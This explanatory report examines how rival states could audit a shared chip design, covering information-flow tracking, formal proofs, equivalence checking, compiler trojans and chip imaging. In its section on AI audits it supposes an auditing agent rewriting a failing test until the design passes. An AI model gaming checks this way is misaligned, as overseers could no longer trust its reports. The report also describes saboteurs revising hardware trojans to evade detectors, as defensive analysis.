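Information-flow tracking gives every signal in the RTL a label. The auditor labels a key or other sensitive data as secret, and that label spreads to every signal the secret influences. It spreads when the circuit copies the secret or combines it with other data, and also when the secret only decides which of two values a signal takes, because anyone who saw that signal would learn something about the secret. The auditor then writes a rule, such as "nothing from this key may reach these outputs", and software reports any of those outputs that picks up the label. According to *Hardware Information Flow Tracking*, by Hu, Ardeshiricham and Kastner, the technique can detect malicious changes as well as honest mistakes.

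Researchers from the University of California, San Diego, tried this with OpenTitan and the software company Cycuity on OpenTitan's controller for one-time-programmable (OTP) memory. The controller uses a constant key built into the circuit to encrypt the device's root secret and other sensitive values before storing them. The team tested the rule that this key "should not be read on the OTP outputs" (Rizzo and Oberg, *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust*).

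In *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification*, Meza and Kastner (2023) mapped 11,579 signals in the controller and 32,084 possible flows between them. Of the 19 outputs, six had no path from the key, two had a path that was not used in the simulation, and 11 picked up the key's label.

Meza and Kastner describe this as a leak, while Rizzo and Oberg report that key information left the controller only in scrambled form. Both accounts can be right, because a label shows that an output depends on the key, but not whether someone could work out the key from that output. Everything the controller encrypts or decrypts depends on the key, so a person has to judge which flows are dangerous.

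One flow did expose a weakness. The scrambling circuit mixes data with the key over several rounds, and its intermediate values appeared on its output before the last round. A cipher's strength depends on completing all its rounds, so intermediate values can be much easier to attack. Rizzo and Oberg considered the risk low because the controller's outer boundary still protected these values, but OpenTitan fixed the problem anyway.

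A one-line change can be enough to fix this kind of flaw. MITRE's *CWE-1431*, an April 2025 entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, gives an example based on OpenTitan in which such a change keeps the output at zero until the final result is ready. According to Kastner Research Group's *Putting a Name to a Face*, the weakness was common but had not been in the catalogue, so the audit may also have helped designers of other chips.

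Meza and Kastner ran only one basic test of the controller, and a simulation can't reveal a flow that occurs only in states the test never reaches. Anyone can read OpenTitan's code and the fix, but repeating this analysis would take licences for both Radix, Cycuity's commercial tracking tool, and the commercial simulator the researchers ran it with.

### Proving that a processor follows its specification

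Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to check a design for every input, rather than testing a sample of inputs. This is a big advantage against trojans, because the proof also covers the rare input that would trigger one.

lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* applies this to the small processor core in OpenTitan. The official RISC-V specification exists in a language called Sail, which defines exactly what every instruction should do. The proof has four main steps:

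1. A compiler turns the Sail specification into a circuit description that computes the correct state of the processor after each instruction, interrupt or failed attempt to fetch an instruction.
2. Engineers place this description beside Ibex and write about 900 properties that relate the two.
3. A program called a model checker tries to prove each property, mostly by induction. It shows that if the property holds for one or two steps, it must also hold at the next. Properties it has already proved serve as assumptions for later ones.
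4. If a property fails, the checker produces an example of the failure. If the property holds, it can produce a certificate for others to check.

The proof shows that Ibex and the specification, given equivalent inputs, will always perform the same memory operations in the same order. lowRISC used to need a commercial model checker for this, but it has now repeated the whole proof with open tools, which take less than 45 minutes on a good computer. Two rival governments could each run the proof without anyone's permission.

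lowRISC describes the proof's caveats as relatively minor. They concern how Ibex fetches instructions, behaviour that RISC-V leaves unspecified, and the exact configuration of Ibex. An auditor would need to check that the chip uses the configuration in the proof.

The proof also applies only to the RTL, so it would still succeed if someone inserted Dorschel and colleagues' backdoor, which swaps cells in Ibex's layout. It concerns the order of memory operations, so it does not rule out a circuit that leaks a key through its timing or power consumption.

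Besides a correct Ibex, a guarantee processor would need other circuits. Some would implement public standards, such as AES encryption, but there is no ready-made specification for counting an accelerator's operations, so negotiators and engineers would have to write one. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, points out that a proof can't show whether the specification captures what people wanted. If the specification left out one type of operation, a circuit could be proved to match it and still not count those operations.

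These techniques have also exposed weaknesses in other OpenTitan blocks. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) describes a formal check that found a path through which software could read sensitive AES registers. Simulation exposed a flaw in how the accelerator for public-key arithmetic erases its secrets. Organisers of such competitions often plant bugs for contestants to find, so these results are better evidence about the methods than about the production chip.

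### When correct logic is not enough

An attacker who has the chip may be able to recover a key through a side-channel attack, such as measuring the chip's power consumption. A fault attack disturbs the chip, perhaps with a laser, to make it skip a check. Either attack can work on a chip whose logic is correct, so OpenTitan's developers test for them separately from checking the logic.

One of their defences is masking, which HEP's second chip also used. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Pre-Silicon Security Simulation and Verification* describes CocoAlma, a tool that can prove the random shares of a masked secret never combine inside the circuit. Another tool, PROLEAD, simulates the circuit with fixed and random data, then tests statistically whether the circuit's internal values reveal the secret.

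PROLEAD led to perhaps the best example of outsiders improving OpenTitan. In 2023, researchers from three European universities approached the project about analysing its masked AES circuit. The circuit passed, but they noticed a possible weakness in the generator that supplied its random masks. CocoAlma can't check how a generator and the masking work together. Before the first production chip went to the foundry, OpenTitan switched to a type of generator the researchers recommended.

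In a separate formal analysis, lowRISC and several research groups found a way to attack Ibex's lockstep protection, in which a second copy of the processor checks the first. OpenTitan fixed the weakness before production too.

Outsiders can repeat some of these checks more easily than others:

| What the auditor wants to know | Tools used on OpenTitan | Can an outsider repeat the check? |
|---|---|---|
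| Does key information reach an output? | Radix and a commercial simulator | Only with licences |
| Does Ibex follow the RISC-V specification? | Slang, Yosys and rIC3 | Yes |
| Do the shares of a masked secret ever combine? | CocoAlma | Yes, on a netlist the outsider produces |
| Do internal values reveal the secret? | PROLEAD | Yes, on a netlist the outsider produces |
| Can a fault change a result unnoticed? | Research tools and a Synopsys simulator | Partly; some tools are commercial or open only to OpenTitan members |

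The netlist matters because synthesis software can rearrange masked logic so that it still computes the same answer but exposes the secret. An outsider can check a netlist made with Yosys, but Nuvoton's production netlist is not public.

Physical tests cover the finished chip. Fraunhofer AISEC attacked OpenTitan chips with lasers and side-channel measurements, and the project has published a catalogue of such tests for other laboratories to use. But Fraunhofer's public account includes no named weaknesses, so readers can't tell what the laboratory found or how serious it was.

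Outsiders have found flaws in OpenTitan that its own developers missed. It's less clear whether published designs end up with fewer flaws than secret ones. Makers of closed chips may find and fix just as many in private, though a rival state would have no way to know whether they had.

### Audits by AI

AI could make it much cheaper to examine a large design. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a largely automated audit on part of NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. The audit covered the block that receives configuration commands from other parts of a chip. AI agents listed what needed protection, described a possible attack and wrote the tests.

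The tests sent 31 requests to the block. It forwarded 30 of them to other parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission, and the test system flagged all 30 as security violations. The other request went to an unused address.

These 30 flags all point to the same finding, that the block has no permission check. Its requests don't include a field for the sender's privileges. Hasan and colleagues caution that this may not be a vulnerability in a complete chip, since other circuits could block unauthorised requests first. In that case, all 30 flags would be false alarms. The researchers give no false-alarm rate, and they did not test whether the agents could find a hidden trojan.

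The study therefore shows that AI can carry out the steps of an audit, but provides little evidence of how far a treaty could rely on such an audit. Wang warns that AI systems checking a design may share training data and assumptions with the AI that wrote it, and so miss the same mistakes. Running the same flawed check with several models adds little confidence. An agent might also rewrite a failing test until the design passes. Wang recommends keeping the requirements and final checks outside the control of whoever proposes a change. With a public design, each state could go further and use its own AI systems, requirements and engineers.

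### The same tools in an attacker's hands

Anyone can use these tools to look for a flaw and not report it. A saboteur could run the public trojan detectors on a planted change and revise it until none of them detected it. Both tasks take less work with AI.

Defenders have the advantage before manufacturing, when they can fix a flaw by changing a line of code. Afterwards, a flaw may be in every chip, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the auditors missed. This is a reason to publish a treaty chip's design long before production and pay people to attack it. Aarne and Petrie note that open projects usually have limited resources, which governments could easily increase. They also suggest giving security researchers randomly chosen devices to test throughout the life of an agreement.

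### Does tamper protection need secrecy?

Keeping the RTL secret would gain little, since an attacker can insert a trojan using only the layout. The case for secrecy is stronger for the secure enclosure. Cryptographers can publish an encryption method because its security depends on a key that users can keep secret and replace. An enclosure has no exact equivalent of that key, and its protection depends on details such as where the sensors are, what they measure and how quickly they respond. An attacker who knows these details can practise the attack on a copy.

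Some enclosures could derive a key from the electrical properties of their own walls, so that cutting a wall destroys the key. Petrie and Aarne warn that measuring the walls might take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds. Someone who knew that a device relied only on the slower method would know roughly how long they had to attack it.

Petrie and Aarne think this kind of secrecy is common because attackers have a bigger advantage in physical security than in cryptography. That would explain why the makers of the four devices with the top FIPS 140 rating publish so little about their defences. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although someone did break an older IBM device. This record is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show whether secrecy protected the devices or how well they would resist an attack by a state.

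Secrecy would help much less in a treaty between rival states. The most dangerous attackers would be the participating states, and they would know the design if they had reviewed it or helped create it. If only one state knew the design, it would understand the enclosure's weaknesses best, and its rivals would have to trust the enclosure anyway.

The states could still keep the design from everyone else. This would make attacks harder for criminals and for states outside the agreement, which matters if breaking one device is enough to steal a valuable model. But it would also shut out independent researchers like those who found the problem with OpenTitan's random masks, and other countries would have to trust the participants' claim that the enclosure was sound.

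A better compromise might be to publish the design and give each device its own secret. Enclosures that derive a key from random differences in their walls are similar, since knowing how the walls are made does not reveal a particular device's key. An attacker would still learn a lot about the sensors from the published design, so the enclosure would have to withstand someone who knew how it worked.

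### Flaws that look like mistakes

A hidden trigger is hard to explain away once someone finds it, so a careful saboteur might prefer to leave out a safeguard. The weakness in OpenTitan's scrambling circuit was a missing safeguard. Nothing suggests that anyone introduced it on purpose, but a saboteur could have written the same code, then passed it off as a mistake and accepted the fix when researchers found it.

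An odd design choice can be just as deniable. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that uses two fixed constants. Whoever chose them could have picked values that made its output predictable, and the standard did not explain where one of them came from. People were also suspicious of some unexplained tables of numbers in DES, but researchers later found that these tables protected the cipher against an attack that was not publicly known at the time. Outsiders may therefore take years to find out whether an unexplained choice is a backdoor or a defence.

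Aarne and Petrie recommend that designers justify every choice to reviewers from all sides. If a constant comes from a public procedure that anyone can repeat, its designer had little room to pick a convenient value. If nobody can explain why a design uses one option instead of a simpler or safer one, reviewers can insist on changing it without proving bad intent.

Open projects already keep part of such a record. OpenTitan has a public history of more than 33,000 changes to its own code and Ibex's, and thousands of discussions of problems and proposed fixes. Reasons recorded when a change is made are more useful than explanations written after someone has found a flaw, though a skilled saboteur could record a plausible reason too.

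Omissions are harder to deal with, because people rarely record a reason for something they forgot. Writing the rules first helps. If a specification says that no intermediate value may leave an encryption circuit, a missing safeguard breaks that rule whether or not the designer left it out on purpose, and a tool can search for the violation. Reviewers of an enclosure have fewer such rules. Aarne and Petrie describe physical protection as a less established science, so the record might show only that experts from every side had agreed on the design.

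## How can an auditor tell whether the design tools altered the circuit?

Reviewers read the RTL source code, but the foundry receives a layout that software generated from it. If someone has tampered with that software, two states could agree on every line of the source code and still get a chip that does something different from what the code specifies. An auditor therefore has to check that the layout matches the source code.

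Programmers have faced the same problem for decades. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how he had sabotaged a compiler, the program that turns source code into a file a computer can run:

1. He added code that made the compiler recognise the Unix login program and give it a second, secret password.
2. He added more code that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both additions into any new copy of itself.
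3. He compiled and installed this version, then deleted both additions from the source.

From then on, the source code of both programs showed no sign of tampering, but anyone who compiled either one got the sabotaged version. Thompson added that he could have hidden the same trick in other programs that process code, or even in a processor's microcode, where it would be harder to find.

Criminals have since used simpler versions of this attack. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes how a counterfeit copy of Apple's developer software put malicious code into an estimated 4,000 iPhone apps in 2015, even though the apps' own source code was clean.

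### Why reading the tool's source code is not enough

A synthesis program is in effect a compiler for circuits. A sabotaged synthesis program could recognize the RTL that checks signatures and add a few gates so that the circuit accepts a forged one. A sabotaged layout program could do the same by adding or reconnecting cells.

Inspecting a design tool's source code is not enough to show that the tool adds no trojan, because engineers run an executable that someone compiled from that source, along with whatever libraries the tool loads. OpenROAD's *Driving an open-source based vision for a resilient supply chain* presents open source as the answer because people can inspect the code, "ensuring that the EDA tool itself does not add any trojan". Thompson's attack is a direct counterexample to this reasoning.

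In *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) examined several open chip tools, including the synthesis program Yosys. Over 90 percent of the functions in Yosys's executable came from third-party libraries. Some of the libraries that chip tools use had not been updated in more than a decade. In a laboratory test, the researchers used a malicious library to alter a design while Yosys was reading it, without changing Yosys's own source code. The alteration inserted a component that did not exist, which made later steps fail. The test therefore showed that a malicious library can alter a design, but it did not demonstrate a trojan that would escape notice.

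Closed tools are also at risk. Hashmat and colleagues point out that Cadence acknowledged in its 2024 annual report that its products use open-source software and that this could create vulnerabilities.

### Getting the same layout twice

One remedy is a reproducible build. *Kettle* (2026) defines a build as reproducible when the same source, tools, instructions and environment give bit-for-bit identical output on separate machines. For a chip, two states could proceed as follows:

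1. They agree on the exact RTL, PDK, tool versions, scripts and settings, including the starting number for any random choices, and record a hash of each.
2. Each state runs the whole flow on its own computers.
3. They exchange hashes of the finished layouts. Matching hashes mean that the files are identical.

Minor differences between builds can prevent a match. *Kettle* lists timestamps, file paths and the order in which parallel tasks finish, and notes that a single non-reproducible component breaks the guarantee. GDSII layout files have date and time fields, so two identical drawings can have different hashes unless both parties set these fields to the same value.

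If the files differ, the circuits may still be the same. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of reproducibility in secure computing, distinguishes bit-by-bit reproducibility from a weaker "semantic" kind, in which the outputs differ but behave identically. A script in *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026) makes a similar comparison between two layouts by extracting their connections and checking which pins each wire joins. It reports broken or shorted wires, but not wires that have only become wider. In two edited layouts that the researchers examined closely, it found the same 461 connections before and after the edit. Since the script identifies wires by the pins they connect, an auditor would have to check the transistors inside each cell separately.

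Reproducible chip layouts should be feasible, but there is little published evidence for this. Kourzanov and Anmol use Guix, a software manager that can rebuild a tool and everything it depends on from recorded versions, but they have not yet extended their work to layout. *CktFormalizer* (2026) runs OpenROAD's flow inside a container, a package that holds a program and the software it needs. But the container is labeled "latest", which normally refers to the newest version, so someone repeating the run a year later might get different software. Neither paper reports two independent parties producing an identical layout. That experiment would cost very little for a block as small as Ibex.

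A match would rule out tampering confined to one state's computers or scripts, but not a trojan in a program that both states had downloaded from the same place, because both would then produce the same corrupted layout.

### Checking the tool with a second compiler

Wheeler's remedy for Thompson's attack is diverse double-compiling, which develops an idea by the programmer Henry Spencer. Suppose an auditor suspects that a compiler, A, which was built by compiling its own source code, contains something that the source does not show. The auditor also has an unrelated compiler, T.

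1. The auditor compiles A's source with T. The resulting program has different bytes from A, because T generates different machine code, but it should behave as A's source says.
2. The auditor uses this new program to compile A's source again.
3. The auditor compares the result with the original A, byte by byte.

The two files should be identical, because a compiler's output should depend on its source code and not on which compiler built it. If A contains Thompson's trojan, the rebuilt version will lack it and the two files will differ. The method requires A to be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input.

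An attacker could escape detection by putting the same trojan in compiler T, but the auditor can choose T after the attack, use several different compilers, or write a new one. Two rival states could each choose their own compiler. Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one deliberately corrupted compiler. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler for rebuilding software from source, later got bit-for-bit identical results on three operating systems. Wheeler cautions that this adds only limited confidence, because the three systems all used versions of GCC and shared many other components.

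The same idea could work for chip tools. An auditor would build Yosys from source with two unrelated compilers, run both copies on the same RTL and compare the netlists. Layout programs may be harder to test this way because they do a lot of floating-point arithmetic, which different compilers can round differently. Wheeler describes only one real-world use of the method, with GNU Mes, so its value for chip design is still untested.

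Even a perfect match shows only that the tool corresponds to its source code. Someone still has to read that source, and Yosys has had more than 550 contributors. For closed tools, the auditor would also need the makers to provide the source.

A more ambitious approach is to prove that the tool itself is correct, so nobody has to check each output. *Formal Verification of Hardware Synthesis* (2013) does this for a compiler that turns a small hardware language into RTL. The steps from RTL to layout would need separate proofs.

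### Checking what the tool produced

Equivalence checking avoids most of these questions. The auditor checks whether the netlist the tool produced does the same thing as the RTL, without needing to know how the tool works.

Chip companies have long used this technique to catch mistakes. CCC and SRC's *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, a report on a 2013 workshop held by two American research organisations, describes heavy use of automatic proofs between the RTL and the later stages of design. It also criticises the industry for mostly checking whether a chip did what its designers intended and neglecting the question "Does it do anything else?" A proof of equivalence covers both questions for this step, since any extra logical behaviour would be a difference between the two versions of the design.

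A small selector circuit illustrates the method. It has two data inputs, *a* and *b*, and a control input, *s*. The output is *a* when *s* is 1 and *b* when *s* is 0:

y = (s AND a) OR (NOT s AND b)

Suppose the synthesis tool builds this from four NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise.

- n = s NAND s, which is the same as NOT s
- p = s NAND a
- q = n NAND b
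- z = p NAND q

The checker feeds the same inputs to both circuits and combines their outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ. The circuits are equivalent if no input can make the XOR output 1. There are only eight cases here:

| s | a | b | y (from the RTL) | p | q | z (from the netlist) | y XOR z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
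| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is always 0, so the tool preserved the function. If the tool had connected *a* instead of *b* to the third gate, the checker would have reported a counterexample, such as s = 0, a = 0, b = 1. The RTL gives 1 for that input, and the faulty netlist would give 0.

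Real circuits have far too many inputs for a table, so the checker uses a SAT solver, a program that either finds inputs that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist.

Suppose a sabotaged tool adds a trojan to a block with a 64-bit input, and the block gives the wrong output for exactly one of the about 18 billion billion possible input values. A billion random tests would have a chance of about 5 in 100 billion of hitting that value, and trying every value at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. A solver can instead work backwards through the gates from the XOR. The XOR can output 1 only if the trojan's trigger is active, and the trigger is active only if each of the 64 bits has a particular value, so the solver can find those bits and report the triggering input to the auditor.

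Most chips also have registers, so their outputs depend on earlier inputs. The checker usually pairs each register in the RTL with one in the netlist and proves that the logic between registers is equivalent. A trojan that activates after a certain number of clock cycles needs extra registers to count them. These have no counterpart in the RTL, so the checker allows them to hold any value and searches for one that changes the result.

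Multiplication is harder to check, because two multipliers can have very different internal structures. This matters for a guarantee processor that rechecks an accelerator's matrix arithmetic. In *RTLREX* (2026), an AI agent reconstructs RTL from a netlist and then proves the two equivalent. For one test circuit, which had 830 input bits and added 13 products, the agent created an intermediate circuit and separately proved it equivalent to the netlist and to the RTL.

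### How far open tools can carry the checks

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes an unusually well-documented attempt to verify a chip design. Hickey worked with AI agents to design a small RISC-V chip for Tiny Tapeout, a service that manufactures small community designs together. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the step from the specification to some of the design files. Yosys then checked that the netlist matched the RTL. Lean could not do this check because, as of August 2026, no public program could translate Verilog in general into a form Lean could use. The chip did not yet exist, and delivery was due in May 2027.

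The submitted layout has 11,212 logic cells, and about a quarter of them correspond to nothing in the source. The layout software added 2,611 to repair timing and 214 to distribute the clock. These additions are normal, but an attacker could hide a trojan among them. Many of the cells are added after synthesis, so an auditor has to check the final netlist as well as the one that synthesis produced.

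In *HWRE-Bench*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) made their designs with Yosys and OpenROAD, extracted a netlist from each finished layout, and proved it equivalent to the netlist from the design flow. They call this extraction "mechanical". AI agents that received only a layout, a specification and the PDK wrote their own extraction programs. One agent noticed that some wires had no source, realised that its program had missed a metal layer, and fixed the program. Each state could therefore have its own extractor written from scratch, which would make the extractors less likely to share a flaw.

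The agents were less reliable at finding faults. Zhou and colleagues planted eight defects in a design of 2,072 cells and told the agents how many there were. To pass, an agent had to write tests that accepted a correct design and exposed every defect. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol passed in two of four valid runs when working from the layout and in three of five when working from the netlist. The provider's safety filters stopped 16 percent of its runs on these audit tasks, so an auditor who relied on a commercial model might have some of that work blocked.

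Open-source software can also run the layout-versus-schematic check for a real factory's process. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* describes a flow that uses KLayout and the comparison program Netgen with IHP's open PDK.

These checks are only as trustworthy as the checking software. Hickey's flow used Yosys for both synthesis and equivalence checking, so one corrupted library could in principle add a trojan and then hide it. An auditor should use a checker from a different source, preferably one that writes out its proof. A much smaller program can then verify the proof, and each state could write its own version of that program.

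### What a proof of equivalence leaves out

An equivalence proof assumes that the library describes each cell correctly, so one false description would invalidate the proof. The auditor still has to extract the transistors from each cell's drawing and work out what they do.

The proof also assumes that signals arrive on time. A sabotaged layout tool could route one wire so that its signal arrives late when the chip is hot, causing a logically correct circuit to produce a wrong value. Timing analysis should catch this, but Hashmat and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which a corrupted library makes the timing program accept timing violations. A second timing program would help, though both would probably use the same delay figures from the foundry.

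The equivalence proof does not cover analog circuits, such as OpenTitan's sensors and its source of random bits, because their signals are not limited to ones and zeros. It also does not cover side channels. A netlist would pass the equivalence check even if synthesis had undone the masking that protects against side-channel attacks, so the auditor would have to repeat the masking tests on the final netlist.

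Design tools add the scan chain used for testing after the RTL is finished, so the netlist can do things in test mode that the RTL can't. Engineers therefore normally tell the checker to assume that test mode is off. The proof then doesn't cover test mode, when a scan chain might expose keys. RTL can also leave a circuit's behaviour undefined for inputs that the designers never expect, and the design tools may then implement any behaviour for those inputs. A careful specification would define as many of these cases as possible.

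### Does the tool have to be open?

A closed tool can produce a netlist that an open program then proves correct. The auditor doesn't need to know how the tool arrived at the netlist, any more than someone checking a completed sudoku needs to know how the player solved it. But the auditor does need to see the files:

| What the auditor wants to check | Files needed |
|---|---|
| The netlist matches the RTL | RTL, netlist, and the logical function of every cell |
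| The layout matches the netlist | Netlist, layout, and the foundry's rules for recognising devices and connections |
| The cells do what the library says | Transistor-level drawings and descriptions of every cell and macro |
| Signals arrive on time | Netlist, layout, and the foundry's delay and wiring data |

Open tools are therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for an audit. A chip designed with OpenROAD on a confidential PDK may be harder to audit than one designed with Synopsys software on IHP's open PDK, if the second chip's designers publish its netlist and layout.

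*ZTEE*, an article by the blockchain research company Flashbots, proposes a way to check a layout without publishing confidential files. A foundry would give selected verifiers access to the layout and PDK, and they would publicly confirm that the layout follows from a published netlist. One honest verifier might be enough to expose a false claim, but Flashbots concedes that letting the foundry choose the verifiers limits trust in them. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the verifiers. Each proof would take a great deal of computation, but a design would need only a few. Outsiders would also need some assurance that the secret PDK describes its cells accurately.

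Another option is to withhold part of the design from a suspect tool. *TPAD* (2015) adds a circuit that detects trojans in the main one, and processes the two separately so that no tool receives the complete design. A tool that altered the main circuit would then lack the information needed to evade the detector. The chip needs extra circuitry, and the designers have to keep the two circuits separate throughout the design flow.

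Open tools still have practical advantages for a treaty. Each state can run them without a licence, rebuild them with its own compiler, and keep using them if relations with the vendor's country deteriorate. But requiring them for synthesis would mean accepting worse circuits. *ForgeEDA* (2025) compared Yosys with Synopsys's Design Compiler on 20 designs. Yosys could not read four of them, and on the other 16 its circuits averaged 1.77 times the size and 1.2 times the delay of Design Compiler's. ETH Zurich's work on Basilisk has since narrowed the gap.

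The two states could avoid much of this penalty by using commercial software to create the netlist and open software to check it. They would probably want to switch off optimisations that move or merge registers, because these prevent the checker from pairing registers one to one, which makes the proof much harder.

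## How can an auditor tell whether the finished chip matches the published layout?

Even if a layout matches its source code, the foundry might make a different chip, so an auditor also has to examine the silicon. The most thorough method is to strip the chip and photograph its layers with a scanning electron microscope, which can show details a few nanometres across. The electrons don't travel far into the material, as the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* explains, so the auditor has to remove whatever covers the layer of interest, which destroys the chip.

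### Photographing a chip from behind

The best public test of this approach is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four real chips with their layouts. The chips came from 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. Moos had designed them for earlier research, so the team had both the layout files and the chips.

Nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip, so a "red team" altered the layout files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. For someone comparing the two, the effect is the same. The red team made ten changes per chip at random positions. Four made it look as if the foundry had put a logic cell where the layout had only filler, and six made it look as if the foundry had replaced one logic cell with another. A "blue team" then searched for the changes without knowing what or where they were:

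1. They milled and etched away the silicon on the back of each chip until they reached the lowest layer, which contains the standard cells.
2. They photographed this layer with an electron microscope and stitched thousands of images together.
3. They lined up the result with the layout, correcting small distortions from the stitching.
4. Where the layout had filler, software looked for vias, the small vertical metal connections that logic cells need.
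5. Everywhere else, the software compared each cell with another cell that had the same name in the layout.

In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues analysed the same images with a different method. The table gives both sets of results.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area photographed (square millimetres) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
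| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Added cells found, 2023 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found, 2023 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms about replaced cells, 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found, 2026 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms about replaced cells, 2026 | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised 517 false alarms, including 21 about added cells, which is few enough for people to check by eye. Dirt caused many of the false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, so Ruhr University Bochum expects better results from a clean room.

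The 2026 method reduces each cell to a pattern of dots, one for each via. It combines 50 examples of every cell type into a clean reference pattern, then flags any cell that matches another type better than the type named in the layout. The method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. But at 65 nm, the software misidentified bright blemishes as vias, which caused the thousands of false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two methods together, since they tend to fail on different images.

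Both results come from changes that the red team placed at random. A skilled attacker would instead swap look-alike cells, as Dorschel and colleagues did when they designed their backdoor in Ibex. Sharper images would not reveal every such swap, because some pairs of cells have identical via patterns. The 28 nm library has five such pairs, and a designer would have to avoid nine cell types to eliminate them. The older libraries have at most one each, so a guarantee processor made in an older process would be easier to audit.

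Photographs of the lowest layer also don't show the wiring above it. A foundry could leave every cell in place and reconnect a wire so that a failed check counts as passed. To detect this, the auditor would have to strip a second chip from the front, one layer at a time. That costs more because the layers contain many materials. Researchers are also still working on software that traces wires reliably. Neither approach would normally reveal a change in doping.

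The time needed grows with the size of the chip. At the speed of the 90 nm test, photographing one layer of the 34-square-millimetre Basilisk would take one microscope about 23 days. Nvidia's H100, with a die of about 800 square millimetres, would take more than three years at the speed of the 28 nm test, and its features are much smaller than 28 nm. This is another reason to put the trusted functions in a small, separate chip.

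### X-rays and infrared light

X-rays pass through a chip, so they can show all its layers without anyone removing them. No X-ray lens can focus on features this small, but a technique called ptychography doesn't need one. The operator moves the chip through a beam in small, overlapping steps while a detector records how the X-rays scatter. A computer combines these patterns into an image, and images from many angles give a three-dimensional map.

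In 2024, a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used this technique to map part of a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, a record. The sample was less than 5 micrometres wide, and the team had cut it out of the chip with an ion beam. An earlier variant called laminography works on flat samples, so the die can stay in one piece. It reached a resolution of 18.9 nanometres on a 16 nm chip. That scan covered a circle 40 micrometres across in two days, and at the same rate one square millimetre would take more than four years.

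Faster equipment should shorten scans. The 4-nanometre image took 40 hours of data collection, which a planned upgrade of the Swiss X-ray source could in theory reduce to one hour, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). The upgrade has since taken place, and *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) describes a beamline with entirely new optics. If laminography also became 40 times faster, imaging a square millimetre would still take about 40 days. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that high-resolution X-ray methods are too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. They are developing scans that use a chip's regular layers to save time and reduce radiation damage.

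Other laboratories are working with larger pieces. *BeST* (2026) describes a scan of a commercial 40 nm microcontroller at a German synchrotron, a building-sized X-ray source. The resulting map consists of cubes 8.8 nanometres wide, although the smallest detail it can resolve may be larger. Before the scan, the researchers exposed the die and thinned it from the back. A die prepared this way may survive the X-rays but is unlikely to return to service.

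Two states may not want to depend on a third country's synchrotron, and a smaller machine might be enough for older chips. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) describe an X-ray scanner they built into an electron microscope at NIST and used to map wiring in a 130 nm chip at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. Scanning a region of about 25 by 10 micrometres took just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours for their previous detector, and they estimate that under two hours would have given similar quality. Even at two hours per region, a square millimetre would take 11 months. They also had to grind the chip down to six layers of circuitry and coat its back with platinum, so it no longer worked afterwards.

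Infrared imaging gives much less detail but does not damage the chip. Silicon becomes transparent to light at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, and ordinary camera sensors can still detect some of that light. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) uses a modified digital camera to photograph a chip through its back while it is still attached to its circuit board. This works only if the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed, as many modern packages do.

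Each exposure takes several seconds. Huang took the first pictures by hand, but Halfacree reports in *Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS Robot Peers Behind Silicon Chips* that a robot can now scan a chip in minutes. Aaron Becker's MIT thesis (2025) describes a low-cost, fully open-source version of the system.

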